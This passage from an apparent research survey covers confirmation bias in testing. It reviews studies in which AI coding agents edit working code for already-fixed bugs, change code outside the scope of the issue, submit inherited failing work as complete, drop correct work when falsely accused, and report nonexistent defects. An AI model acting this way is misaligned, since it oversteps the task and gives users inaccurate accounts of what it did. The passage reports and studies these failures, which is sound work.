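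*Positive Test Bias in Software Testing Among Professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993), a review by the same group, reports that tests designed to show that the program works outnumber tests that challenge it by about four to one. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they made one up and tested that. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994), testers also talked aloud as they worked, and their comments supported the idea that the specification drives their hypotheses. The closest thing a coding agent has to a specification is often the issue, so the agent may well test the case described there and little else, though studies of people can't establish that.

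The four-to-one figure does not show that the testers were doing a bad job. If a form should accept ages from 0 to 120, entering 30 is a positive test that exposes a form that wrongly rejects 30, while entering −5 is a negative test that exposes a form that accepts anything. The better choice depends on which bug is more likely, as Klayman and Ha's argument would suggest. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues later used the same kind of measure in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, calling testers' behaviour confirmatory when relatively more of their tests are consistent with the specification.

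Two studies tried to link performance on Wason's puzzles to the quality of real software. Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, gave the 2-4-6 task to 36 employees of a European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students in computer engineering. Participants also took a written test based on another Wason puzzle, which uses four cards marked D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check that every D has a 3 on its back. The right answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule, but many people choose D and 3.

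Experience in software made no significant difference to how people tested hypotheses. The more experienced students did better only on puzzles with a software theme. Calikli and Bener then looked at ten releases of one of the company's products. Several developers had often worked on the same file, so the researchers compared 124 groups of developers. Measures from the puzzles explained about 42% of the variation in the share of files with defects.

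This figure probably overstates the link. All the groups came from one project team of 28, including testers, so the same people appear in many groups and the 124 data points are not independent. The measures also include the time people took and their scores on logic questions, so they may partly reflect general reasoning ability.

Calikli, Arslan and Bener report individual results for five developers at what appears to be the same company. The developer who gave up on the number game had the highest share of defective files, at 86%. That developer's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.75 of a developer with no defective files. Two developers with ratios above 1.8 had defects in 20% and 38% of their files. These results show no sign of a link between the ratio and defects, but five developers are too few to rule one out.

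The results for testers are also unclear. Calikli and Bener expected the testers who reported the most bugs to be the best at testing hypotheses, but these testers did worse on the puzzles than those who reported fewer. The testers who reported the most bugs also let more defects through to customers, perhaps because they had worked on the most defective code.

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 student and professional developers who each spent an hour working with language models on their own or open-source projects. The researchers divided the developers' work into 2,013 actions, of which 808 involved a language model. They labelled 77 of these as belief confirmation, meaning that the developer chose an option or read information in a way that suited a prior belief. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 26 of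 the 77 (33.8%).

Zhou and colleagues found no significant link between belief confirmation and reversal. Developers reversed 29.5% of all their actions involving a language model, and at that rate they would have reversed about 23 of the 77 anyway. The study did find a significant link between reversal and fixation, which means sticking to an initial assumption despite new evidence. Developers reversed 33 of 76 such actions, or 43.4%. In one case, a developer pasted in code from ChatGPT that produced an error because of a wrong file path, but blamed the environment and kept duplicating the same cell of code.

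Counting reversals also captures only the mistakes that developers notice. One developer received a faulty debugging answer from ChatGPT, then dismissed a later, correct one because it seemed to repeat the first. If a developer never returns to the correct answer after dismissing it, the record may contain no reversal.

### Language models playing the number game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's game. They wrote groups of four rules and picked starting triples that fitted all four. For example, 89, 67, 2 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". For each triple, each of the four rules served as the hidden rule in a separate episode. The test set had four groups of rules and five starting triples per group, for a total of 80 episodes.

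The model had to state its best guess, propose three numbers, learn whether they fitted the hidden rule, and guess again, for up to 45 turns. Unlike Wason's students, it was never told whether a guess was right. An episode counted as a success if a language model acting as judge decided that any guess matched the rule. Another model turned each guess into a short Python function, and running that function on the next three numbers showed whether they fitted the guess.

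Unlike Wason's ratio, this one compares each test only with the guess just before it. This avoids the flaw in his measure, but it also means that a model's 0.66 can't be compared with a student's 1.79. The ratio also relies on the model working from the guess it states. When Jhaveri and colleagues asked one small model to guess again from the same point, the new guess agreed with the old one about 82% of the time.

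Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, but they count eleven because they ran three of them both with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also tried two prompts borrowed from research on people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model must pick a feature of the example and try numbers that are opposite in that respect. In Dual-Goal, which uses the DAX and MED labels, the model must find both rules. The table gives the success rate, followed by the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.

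| Model | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21%, 0.15 | 36%, 0.35 | 40%, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34%, 0.19 | 48%, 0.26 | 58%, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41%, 0.14 | 61%, 0.54 | 60%, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35%, 0.32 | 46%, 0.48 | 50%, 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50%, 0.36 | 59%, 0.37 | 58%, 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73%, 0.66 | 78%, 0.75 | 78%, 0.77 |
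| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6%, 0.35 | 6%, 0.30 | 8%, 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23%, 0.72 | 29%, 0.90 | 13%, 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33%, 0.50 | 36%, 0.63 | 10%, 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21%, 0.37 | 38%, 0.50 | 20%, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11%, 0.25 | 16%, 0.17 | 14%, 0.34 |

Every ratio is below one, so all the models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. Some learned very little from the answers. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o succeeded only when its first guess, made before any test, was right.

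Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules, both with and without thinking. But turning on thinking mode raised the success of all three Qwen3 models while lowering their ratios, from 0.50 to 0.14 for Qwen3-32B. Thinking must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses or making better use of each answer.

A low ratio does not always indicate bias either because, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, a test that fits a guess can still refute it. In one episode, the starting numbers are −1, −81, −91, and the hidden rule is that all three numbers end in 1. A model that guesses "descending" and tries 9, 5, 2 has run a compatible test, and the answer refutes its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the problem but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a similar game whose hidden rules concern meaning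 instead of numbers, accounts for the overlap between the guess and the true rule when it defines what would falsify the guess.

The two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% across the six runs with thinking. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised it from about 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. The effect also varied with the type of rule. Dual-Goal raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on rules about positive and negative numbers from 40% to 93%, but lowered it on rules about odd and even numbers from 87% to 53%.

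The prompts may have worked partly by making models think longer. Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn as before. But QwQ-32B wrote less under Think-in-Opposites and still did better, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the improvement permanent by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples). They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under Think-in-Opposites and trained models to propose the same tests under the plain prompt. The 72,000 training examples used different rules from those in the final evaluation. Models trained on their own output did about as well as they had with the special prompt. Training the 8B model on the 32B model's output produced the biggest gain, almost tripling the 8B model's success rate.

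Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, including one in which a model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. The fine-tuned models did better at this than the original models, but not as well as the original models did with a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the task.

The other task was competition mathematics, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's final accuracy from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025, an American high-school contest, and from 30% to 40% on a harder set of problems. The gains for the 32B model were small and not statistically significant. On this task, Jhaveri and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, so the gain might have come from additional training on long reasoning and not from learning to look for counterexamples. The model also got feedback each time its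 answer was wrong, which a coding agent often doesn't get.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The game is also very different from a software repository. Tests in the game are quick and always give the correct answer, and the model has to state a guess before each one. A coding agent can often read the faulty code directly, which is a bit like looking up the hidden rule. But its tests can be slow or unreliable, and nothing forces it to state a hypothesis before it edits a file. Jhaveri and colleagues list debugging among the settings that future work should examine.

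## Experiments in which the reported bug has already been fixed

A coding agent that wrongly takes a bug to be real may edit a working program, whereas a model that sticks with a wrong guess in the number game does no damage. We can test for this directly by fixing a bug, giving an agent the old report, and seeing whether it changes the code anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues did this in May 2026 with a benchmark called FixedBench, the source of the 35 to 65% figure quoted earlier.

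### How FixedBench works

FixedBench uses 200 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. In the main version, the resolved task, the repository already contains the developers' fix, so the agent should leave the program alone. Two other versions are included for comparison. In the novel task, the bug is still there, as in ordinary SWE-bench. In the partial task, a weaker model has already attempted a fix that doesn't work.

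The benchmark also varies how easily an agent can find out that the bug is gone. In the easiest setup, the fix is the latest entry in the project's Git history, and the agent can run the program straight away. In the hardest, the history is missing, and the agent must install the required packages before it can run any tests.

The benchmark ignores changes to tests, comments and documentation, and counts a run with no other changes as an abstention. Under this rule, a script that an agent wrote to reproduce the bug and didn't delete could count as an edit to the program. This probably didn't happen often, because the highest abstention rates came from a prompt that required agents to reproduce the bug first.

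Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, mostly in their developers' own harnesses. In the best scenario, where the prompt contained only the issue text, the best model still made unneeded edits in about a third of runs.

### The wording of the request

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. For the best scenario, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent correctly abstained, with 95% confidence intervals.

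| Prompt | Instructions besides the issue | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | None | 65.0% ± 6.6 | 60.5% ± 6.8 |
| Edit | Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 36.5% ± 6.7 |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the issue first, then fix it and check the fix | 65.5% ± 6.6 | 47.5% ± 6.9 |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the issue first; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it and check the fix | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 88.5% ± 4.4 |

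Compared with the plain issue, the abstain-or-fix prompt raised correct abstention by 15.5 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for GPT-5.4 mini, both statistically significant differences. GPT-5.3 Codex improved by a similar amount, from 57.6% to 83.5%, in the open-source harness Sorcar. The prompt didn't make agents noticeably worse at fixing real bugs. When the bug was still in the code, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 70.0% to 72.5% of tasks with every prompt, and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 60.8% to 69.0%.

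The reproduce prompt made no difference to Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini abstained significantly less often with it than with the plain issue. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that reproducing a bug isn't enough, and that agents need to know that abstaining counts as success. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reproduction, because the prompt then requests a fix whatever the agent finds, so an agent that follows it literally has to change something. A cleaner test would be to ask the agent to reproduce the bug and report the result, without saying what to do next.

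Agents also did worse when evidence was harder to get. In the worst scenario, with the plain issue as the prompt, Sonnet 4.6 correctly abstained only 50.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 52.5%. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, the rates were 72.9% and 85.0%, so the agents could often do the necessary checking when the prompt called for it.

Making it easier to detect that the bug was already fixed helped only partly. In one variant of the best scenario, the repository already contained a passing test for the reported bug, so running it would have indicated that the bug was gone. With the plain issue, correct abstention rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but both models still made unneeded edits in more than a quarter of runs.

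Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort had little effect on how often it abstained. Across four levels of effort, from lowest to highest, Gloaguen and colleagues measured abstention rates of 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8%, each with a margin of about seven points. In the main experiment, the same model abstained 60.5% of the time at the highest level, which is below all four of these rates, so the rise could easily be noise. With only four levels, even a perfectly steady rise gives a p-value of 0.083, so their test could not have found a significant trend. The results make a large benefit from more reasoning unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

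### What agents did before editing

To see what led to an unneeded edit, Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 of Sonnet 4.6's traces and defined ten behaviours, several of which can occur in the same run:

- checking the Git history for a fix
- stating that the bug is already fixed
- running an older version of the code to confirm that the bug once existed
- reproducing the bug before editing the program
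- reproducing it only after editing the program
- adding a fallback as extra protection
- adding a test
- fixing a similar problem instead of the reported one
- making an edit that doesn't change what the program does
- undoing its own changes

They then used GPT-5.4 as a judge to label the traces in place of a person. The judge saw the agent's commands and their outputs but not the agent's reasoning, which had misled it in an earlier check. On 50 traces that people had also labelled, people agreed with 80.5% of the labels the judge assigned (its precision), and the judge found 75.0% of the labels people had assigned (its recall). The largest disagreement was over edits with no effect, which the judge reported more often than people did.

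The next table compares Sonnet 4.6's runs with the plain issue as the prompt, in the best scenario.

| Behaviour | Runs in which the agent abstained | Runs with an unneeded edit |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the Git history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Stated that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

Agents that abstained were more likely to have looked for evidence first. This correlation does not show that looking for evidence led them to abstain, because some tasks may make it easier both to check for a bug and to see that it is gone. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that adding a test gives agents a harmless way to act.

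Sonnet 4.6 made an unneeded edit in 70 of these 200 runs. Judging from the percentages, the agent had said the bug was already fixed in 18 of the 70 and never said so in the other 52. So with the plain issue, most unneeded edits came from runs in which the agent apparently hadn't discovered that the bug was gone.

With the reproduce prompt, Sonnet 4.6 stated that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but abstained in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it reached the right diagnosis and edited the program anyway. Those runs make up at least 28 of the 69 with an unneeded edit. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, it stated that the bug was gone in 81.0% of runs and abstained in 80.5%. Permission to abstain made the agent abstain more often but barely changed how often it found out that the bug was gone.

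We can't tell whether the judge's mistakes make the 14% figure too high or too low, because Gloaguen and colleagues report precision and recall only for all ten behaviours together. The comparison between the two prompts is more reliable, since the judge probably made similar mistakes on both.

Some agents recognised that the reported bug had already been fixed, then looked for something else to fix. ETH SRI, the research group at ETH Zurich behind the benchmark, describes a run in which the model GLM-5 found the commit that had fixed the bug. It then wrongly identified a bug in an unrelated part of the code and committed a change without checking whether it had any effect. The kernel developer in Li and Coblenz's study who also found that the reported bug had already been fixed did not write a fix.

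According to the judge, 87.1% of Sonnet 4.6's runs with an unneeded edit included a fix for a problem similar to the reported one. Some of those problems may have been real, but FixedBench doesn't check whether they were. It counts every such edit as a failure because the fix was outside the scope of the issue.

### When the earlier fix doesn't work

An agent that always abstained would score perfectly on the resolved task, so the partial task is an important control. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks for which GPT-5 nano had written a patch that failed the tests, applied that patch, and gave the agent the original issue. The code still needed a change, so abstaining was a mistake.

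The next table puts the two tasks side by side and shows how often agents edited the program.

| Model and prompt | Bug fully fixed: edit unneeded | Fix inadequate: edit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 11.5% | 6.4% |

In every row, the agents edited no more often when the code needed an edit than when it didn't. The two columns come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But if the agents could tell a good fix from a bad one, the right-hand figures would be far higher than the left-hand ones. The abstain-or-fix prompt made agents less ready to edit without making them better at recognizing when an edit was needed.

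The agents can tell an untouched bug from a fixed one. On the original code, Sonnet 4.6 resolved about 72% of the tasks, so it must have edited the program at least that often. It had trouble only when somebody had already tried to fix the bug. One possible reason is that a bad patch can fix the exact example in the issue while leaving related cases broken. Reproducing that example then gives the same result for a complete fix and a partial one. A recent commit in the Git history that seems to address the issue could mislead an agent in the same way.

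With the plain issue, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of the partial tasks and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3%. Starting from the original code, they resolved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks, which are harder than average because GPT-5 nano had failed on them. When the agents edited the partly fixed code, they succeeded about as often as they had from the original code, roughly 30% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from runs in which the agent accepted the bad patch, although the agents may have chosen to edit on easier tasks.

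Newer models have the same problem with larger tasks. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected work that other agents had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. They gave five models this work and the original request, without mentioning the earlier attempt. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, GPT-6-Sol's success rate was 65.6% from a clean start and 33.5% from the inherited work. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 72.2% to 20.0%.

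Depending on the model, 58.9 to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked through the inherited changes, ran the package's tests, saw them pass and submitted without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which the same model had passed from a clean start. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, treating inherited work as the definition of what remains to be done. GPT-6-Sol was a partial exception, since in 11 of 30 sampled failures it had identified the defect and tried to repair it.

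### Why agents edit working code

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute action bias to training tasks that require a change. Such training rewards models for producing patches and rarely, if ever, for concluding that the code is fine. This would explain why permission to abstain helped much more than extra reasoning did.

They evaluated only finished models, so they did not test this explanation directly. A direct test would train two copies of one model, only one of them with added tasks whose right answer is an empty patch, and compare the two on FixedBench.

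Gloaguen and colleagues also connect the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A bug report implies that the bug exists, and an agent can accept this without checking. They call this task-level sycophancy, and it can occur without the user expressing an opinion or pressuring the agent.

ETH SRI reports that in an earlier version of the experiment, models' abstention rates did not correspond to their SWE-bench scores. The rates corresponded more closely to scores on BullshitBench, which measures how readily a model pushes back against nonsensical requests.

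Neither a bias towards patches nor trust in the bug report explains the partial task results well. In that task, the report's premise is true and a patch is the right answer, so either tendency should have led the model to edit the code. Yet with the plain issue, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 70.7% and 77.3% of runs, respectively. A better description may be that agents often accept the first plausible account of the code, whether that is the bug report or a recent patch that looks like a fix. In both cases, the agent needs a test that could show the account is wrong.

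*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that permission to stop helps agents only when it fits the situation. The researchers gave eight models repair tasks with an added obstacle, such as source files the agent wasn't allowed to change. They then added a tool for handing the problem to a person and told the models to use it for lasting faults in the environment. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the share of runs that used up their whole step budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. In a control condition where the reported bug was already absent, the tool raised the rate of correct responses by only 0.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The instruction about environment faults apparently didn't help agents deal with an outdated bug report.

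### Is an extra edit a failure?

One objection is that these agents did what the user asked. The blog post *coding agents arent broken the instructions are* (2026) argues that agents unsurprisingly act on a request framed as a task, because the framing implies that the user wants action. This is a fair criticism of the edit prompt and, to some extent, of the reproduce prompt. It applies less to the plain issue, which contains no added instruction, although people usually give a coding agent a bug report because they want a fix.

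Explicitly telling the models to leave the code alone if the bug was absent reduced unneeded edits by a little under half for Sonnet 4.6 and by about 70% for GPT-5.4 mini.

An unneeded edit could also be harmless. Gloaguen and colleagues don't report how often the unneeded edits broke the developers' tests. The judge marked 47.1% of Sonnet 4.6's runs with an unneeded edit as including a change that had no effect on the program's behaviour, which is probably an overcount. Such a change takes reviewers time and adds code to maintain, but it doesn't affect the program's users.

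Unnecessary changes can break working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents in projects where AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. In one of these failures, the agent replaced a data type with plain text constants, as the file specified, and the tests could no longer load the type. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment, so the risk depends on the agent. The failure rate can't be used as an estimate for FixedBench, where the prompts don't request a particular rewrite.

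### Other code and newer models

FixedBench contains only Python code from popular projects, which may be in models' training data. An agent that has memorised the developers' fix could recognise that it is already in place and correctly leave the code unchanged. The results might therefore look better than they would on unfamiliar code.

The earlier version partly addresses this, because ETH SRI combined 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with 135 from newer and less well-known projects. GLM-5 and the Claude models abstained in about half of the runs, and most of the others in fewer than 30%. GPT-5.4 mini abstained in only 24%, compared with 60.5% in the later paper. The action bias is evidently not limited to famous projects and may be worse in less familiar ones, but the published figures combine the two groups of tasks. In all 135 of the less familiar tasks, the issue named the commit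 in which the bug had appeared, but most agents still didn't compare that version with the current one.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, found too much editing in Java as well. They gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, small, clean programs and asked them ten times in a row to refactor the code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first round, but the models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. More reasoning effort didn't stop GPT-5.5 from editing. However, the user explicitly asked for changes, so this is weaker evidence than results from tests with stale bug reports.

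They also report that on student programs, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the rounds in which it said no change was needed. This resembles the mismatch between diagnosis and action in FixedBench. However, they identified those statements with a keyword search, which could also match an agent that finishes an edit and then writes that no further changes are needed, so the true rate may be lower.

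*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when told that their correct work is faulty. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent's files support the existing work, but the agent cannot access the facts that would settle the matter. The agent should keep the work and ask for evidence. Across 14 models, the share of runs in which false accusations led the agent to damage correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%.

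Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence supporting the work. When Mao and colleagues added a rule requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, the damage rate for two models fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. They did not test the rule on true accusations, so it might also make agents ignore real faults, as the abstain-or-fix prompt did.

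*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured how often agents gave in to mistaken criticism and how often they rejected valid corrections. Telling Gemini models to stand firm made them reject valid corrections too. It worked better to have the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind each one and its confidence in them before it read the user's reply. In one set of patch reviews, mistaken criticism made five models abandon a correct position in 8.9 to 28.4% of cases without this record, and in less than 0.3% for every model with it. Writing the same record after reading the criticism helped very little.

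None of these later studies reran FixedBench, so its exact figures come only from one group's tests of models that newer ones have replaced. Two members of that group, Mark Müller and Veselin Raychev, are from LogicStar, which builds coding agents and features the benchmark in *We Study Where Agents Fail. Then We Design Around It*. The company has a commercial interest in showing where other agents fail.

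*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the problem extends beyond code. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files or travel bookings, in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back when they should.

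## Experiments in which models look for defects themselves

Someone other than the model wrote the outdated bug report in FixedBench. When a model reviews code without a report, any nonexistent defect it describes comes from the model itself, as with the hypothetical agent that guards against an empty list no caller can send.

### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 small Python tasks from three standard benchmarks and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. A model saw the task description and one of the two programs, and had to say whether the program met the requirement without running it. Jin and Chen used three prompts:

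- Direct: answer yes or no.
- Explain: answer yes or no, then give a short reason.
- Full: answer yes or no and, if the answer is no, explain the fault and supply corrected code.

The table shows how often each model rejected a correct program, first on the benchmark HumanEval and then on MBPP.

| Model | Direct | Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 35.9% | 58.5%, 74.1% | 73.2%, 87.9% |
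| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6%, 34.7% | 23.2%, 35.1% | 34.1%, 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2%, 58.5% | 34.1%, 55.7% | 36.0%, 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3%, 74.7% | 86.6%, 91.9% | 84.1%, 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9%, 60.9% | 31.1%, 47.8% | 48.8%, 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the full prompt than with the direct one. Asking only for an explanation roughly doubled GPT-4o's rate of these rejections but lowered Mistral's.

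The stricter prompts caught a few more bugs. GPT-4o accepted 23 buggy programs across the two benchmarks with the direct prompt and almost none with the full prompt. But with the full prompt it also rejected 344 more programs that were correct. Each of those rejections was supposed to include corrected code, so they are very close to unneeded fixes.

In the full prompt, the extra steps apply only if the answer is no, so a model that answers yes has nothing more to do. This could encourage the same action bias that Gloaguen and colleagues suspect in coding agents, though Jin and Chen did not test that explanation.

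The explain and full prompts both ask for the verdict before the reasons, so the model commits to an answer before explaining it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether this order matters, using 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. For three models, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point. Combining the two changes, so that the models traced the logic before giving the verdict, raised it by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. Mahmud chose these three models because the combined change had helped them, so the gains may be smaller for others.

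Mahmud tested 12 models, including newer ones, and their false rejection rates varied widely. When the verdict came first, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of correct modules, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.3%, GPT-5.4 28.9% and GPT-4.1 58.8%. Jin and Chen's high rates are therefore a poor guide to the best current models, but models still imagine some defects. A few rejections may be justified. All 12 models rejected one supposedly correct module that turned out not to match its specification.

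Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1% it added a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13.2% it described a boundary error that wasn't there, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. If the model had to name a failing input, others could check its claim.

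Jin and Chen built a filter that, when a model rejects a program, runs both the original and the model's proposed fix. If both pass the tests and behave the same, the filter overturns the rejection. With the full prompt, it cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. But the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which a correct program should pass. A reviewer who had such tests could just run them, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary code review.

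Models can also miss real bugs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-turbo accepted about half of the wrong programs it judged. Language models had written most of those programs, whereas Jin and Chen mostly used faults that people had inserted into correct code. Inserted faults may be easier to spot. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 bugs written by language models but only 9 of 504 made by changing a single operator.

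### Auditing whole repositories

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), from LogicStar and ETH Zurich, the company and university behind FixedBench, tested coding agents on a much larger search. The researchers took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The agents saw only the old code and had to report its defects.

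Agents given a whole repository in one session found less than 1% of these bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore split the projects into 740 small groups of files and ran a separate session for each. The best configuration across the ten models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8% of the bugs this way. No configuration had a precision above 8.1%, so at least 91.9% of the findings from each matched no bug on the list.

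Those unmatched findings can still be real bugs. Suppose an agent correctly reports that a function crashes on an empty list, but no maintainer fixed the crash in those 18 months. The finding would still count against precision.

Even a perfect bug finder would score poorly on this measure. Paina and colleagues estimate from the slow decline in the rate of fixes that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of 26 to 47%, because only 2,457 of them are on the list.

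Paina and colleagues sampled 100 findings from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of other agents to find out how many were real. Each judge had to try to demonstrate the bug by running code. Two models judged every finding, and if they disagreed, two others decided. If those also disagreed, the finding stayed undecided.

| Model and reasoning effort | Findings in all 20 projects | Matched a maintainer's fix | Panel confirmed, of 100 | Panel rejected, of 100 |
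|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 4,204 | 6.9% | 94 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 6,675 | 6.7% | 92 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 8.1% | 93 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 3,093 | 7.6% | 89 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 2,774 | 7.0% | 85 | 10 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, high | 6,029 | 7.0% | 84 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 3,867 | 6.4% | 67 | 25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 8,372 | 4.8% | 65 | 27 |
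| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 5.8% | 62 | 35 |

The last column is the study's closest approximation to a rate of imagined bugs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same precision, but the panel rejected seven times as many of Sonnet 5's findings. If the samples are typical, Sonnet 5 reported about 1,200 bugs that don't exist and GPT-5.4 about 200.

The panel may have confirmed too many findings. One of the researchers graded 180 of them without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed 147 of the same findings. In all nine cases where both reached a verdict and disagreed, the panel had confirmed the finding and the researcher rejected it. By the researcher's grading, between 19% and 43% of these findings were false, depending on how many of the unsure ones were false.

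More reasoning mostly produced more findings. When GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort was raised from the lowest level to the highest, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and the share of listed bugs it found rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, while its precision stayed close to 7%. Paina and colleagues did not have the panel compare effort levels, so we don't know whether the share of imagined bugs changed.

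A real bug may still not be worth fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Agents more often reported local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons (18.5% of agents' findings, against 9.9% of maintainers' fixes), while maintainers more often added support for a kind of input the code had overlooked (18.0% of maintainers' fixes, against 7.7% of agents' findings). Fixing a valid bug is not an unneeded fix as defined here, because the bug exists, but it could still waste a reviewer's time. Some projects already receive large numbers of AI-written bug reports.

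### Reviewing a change and its repaired version

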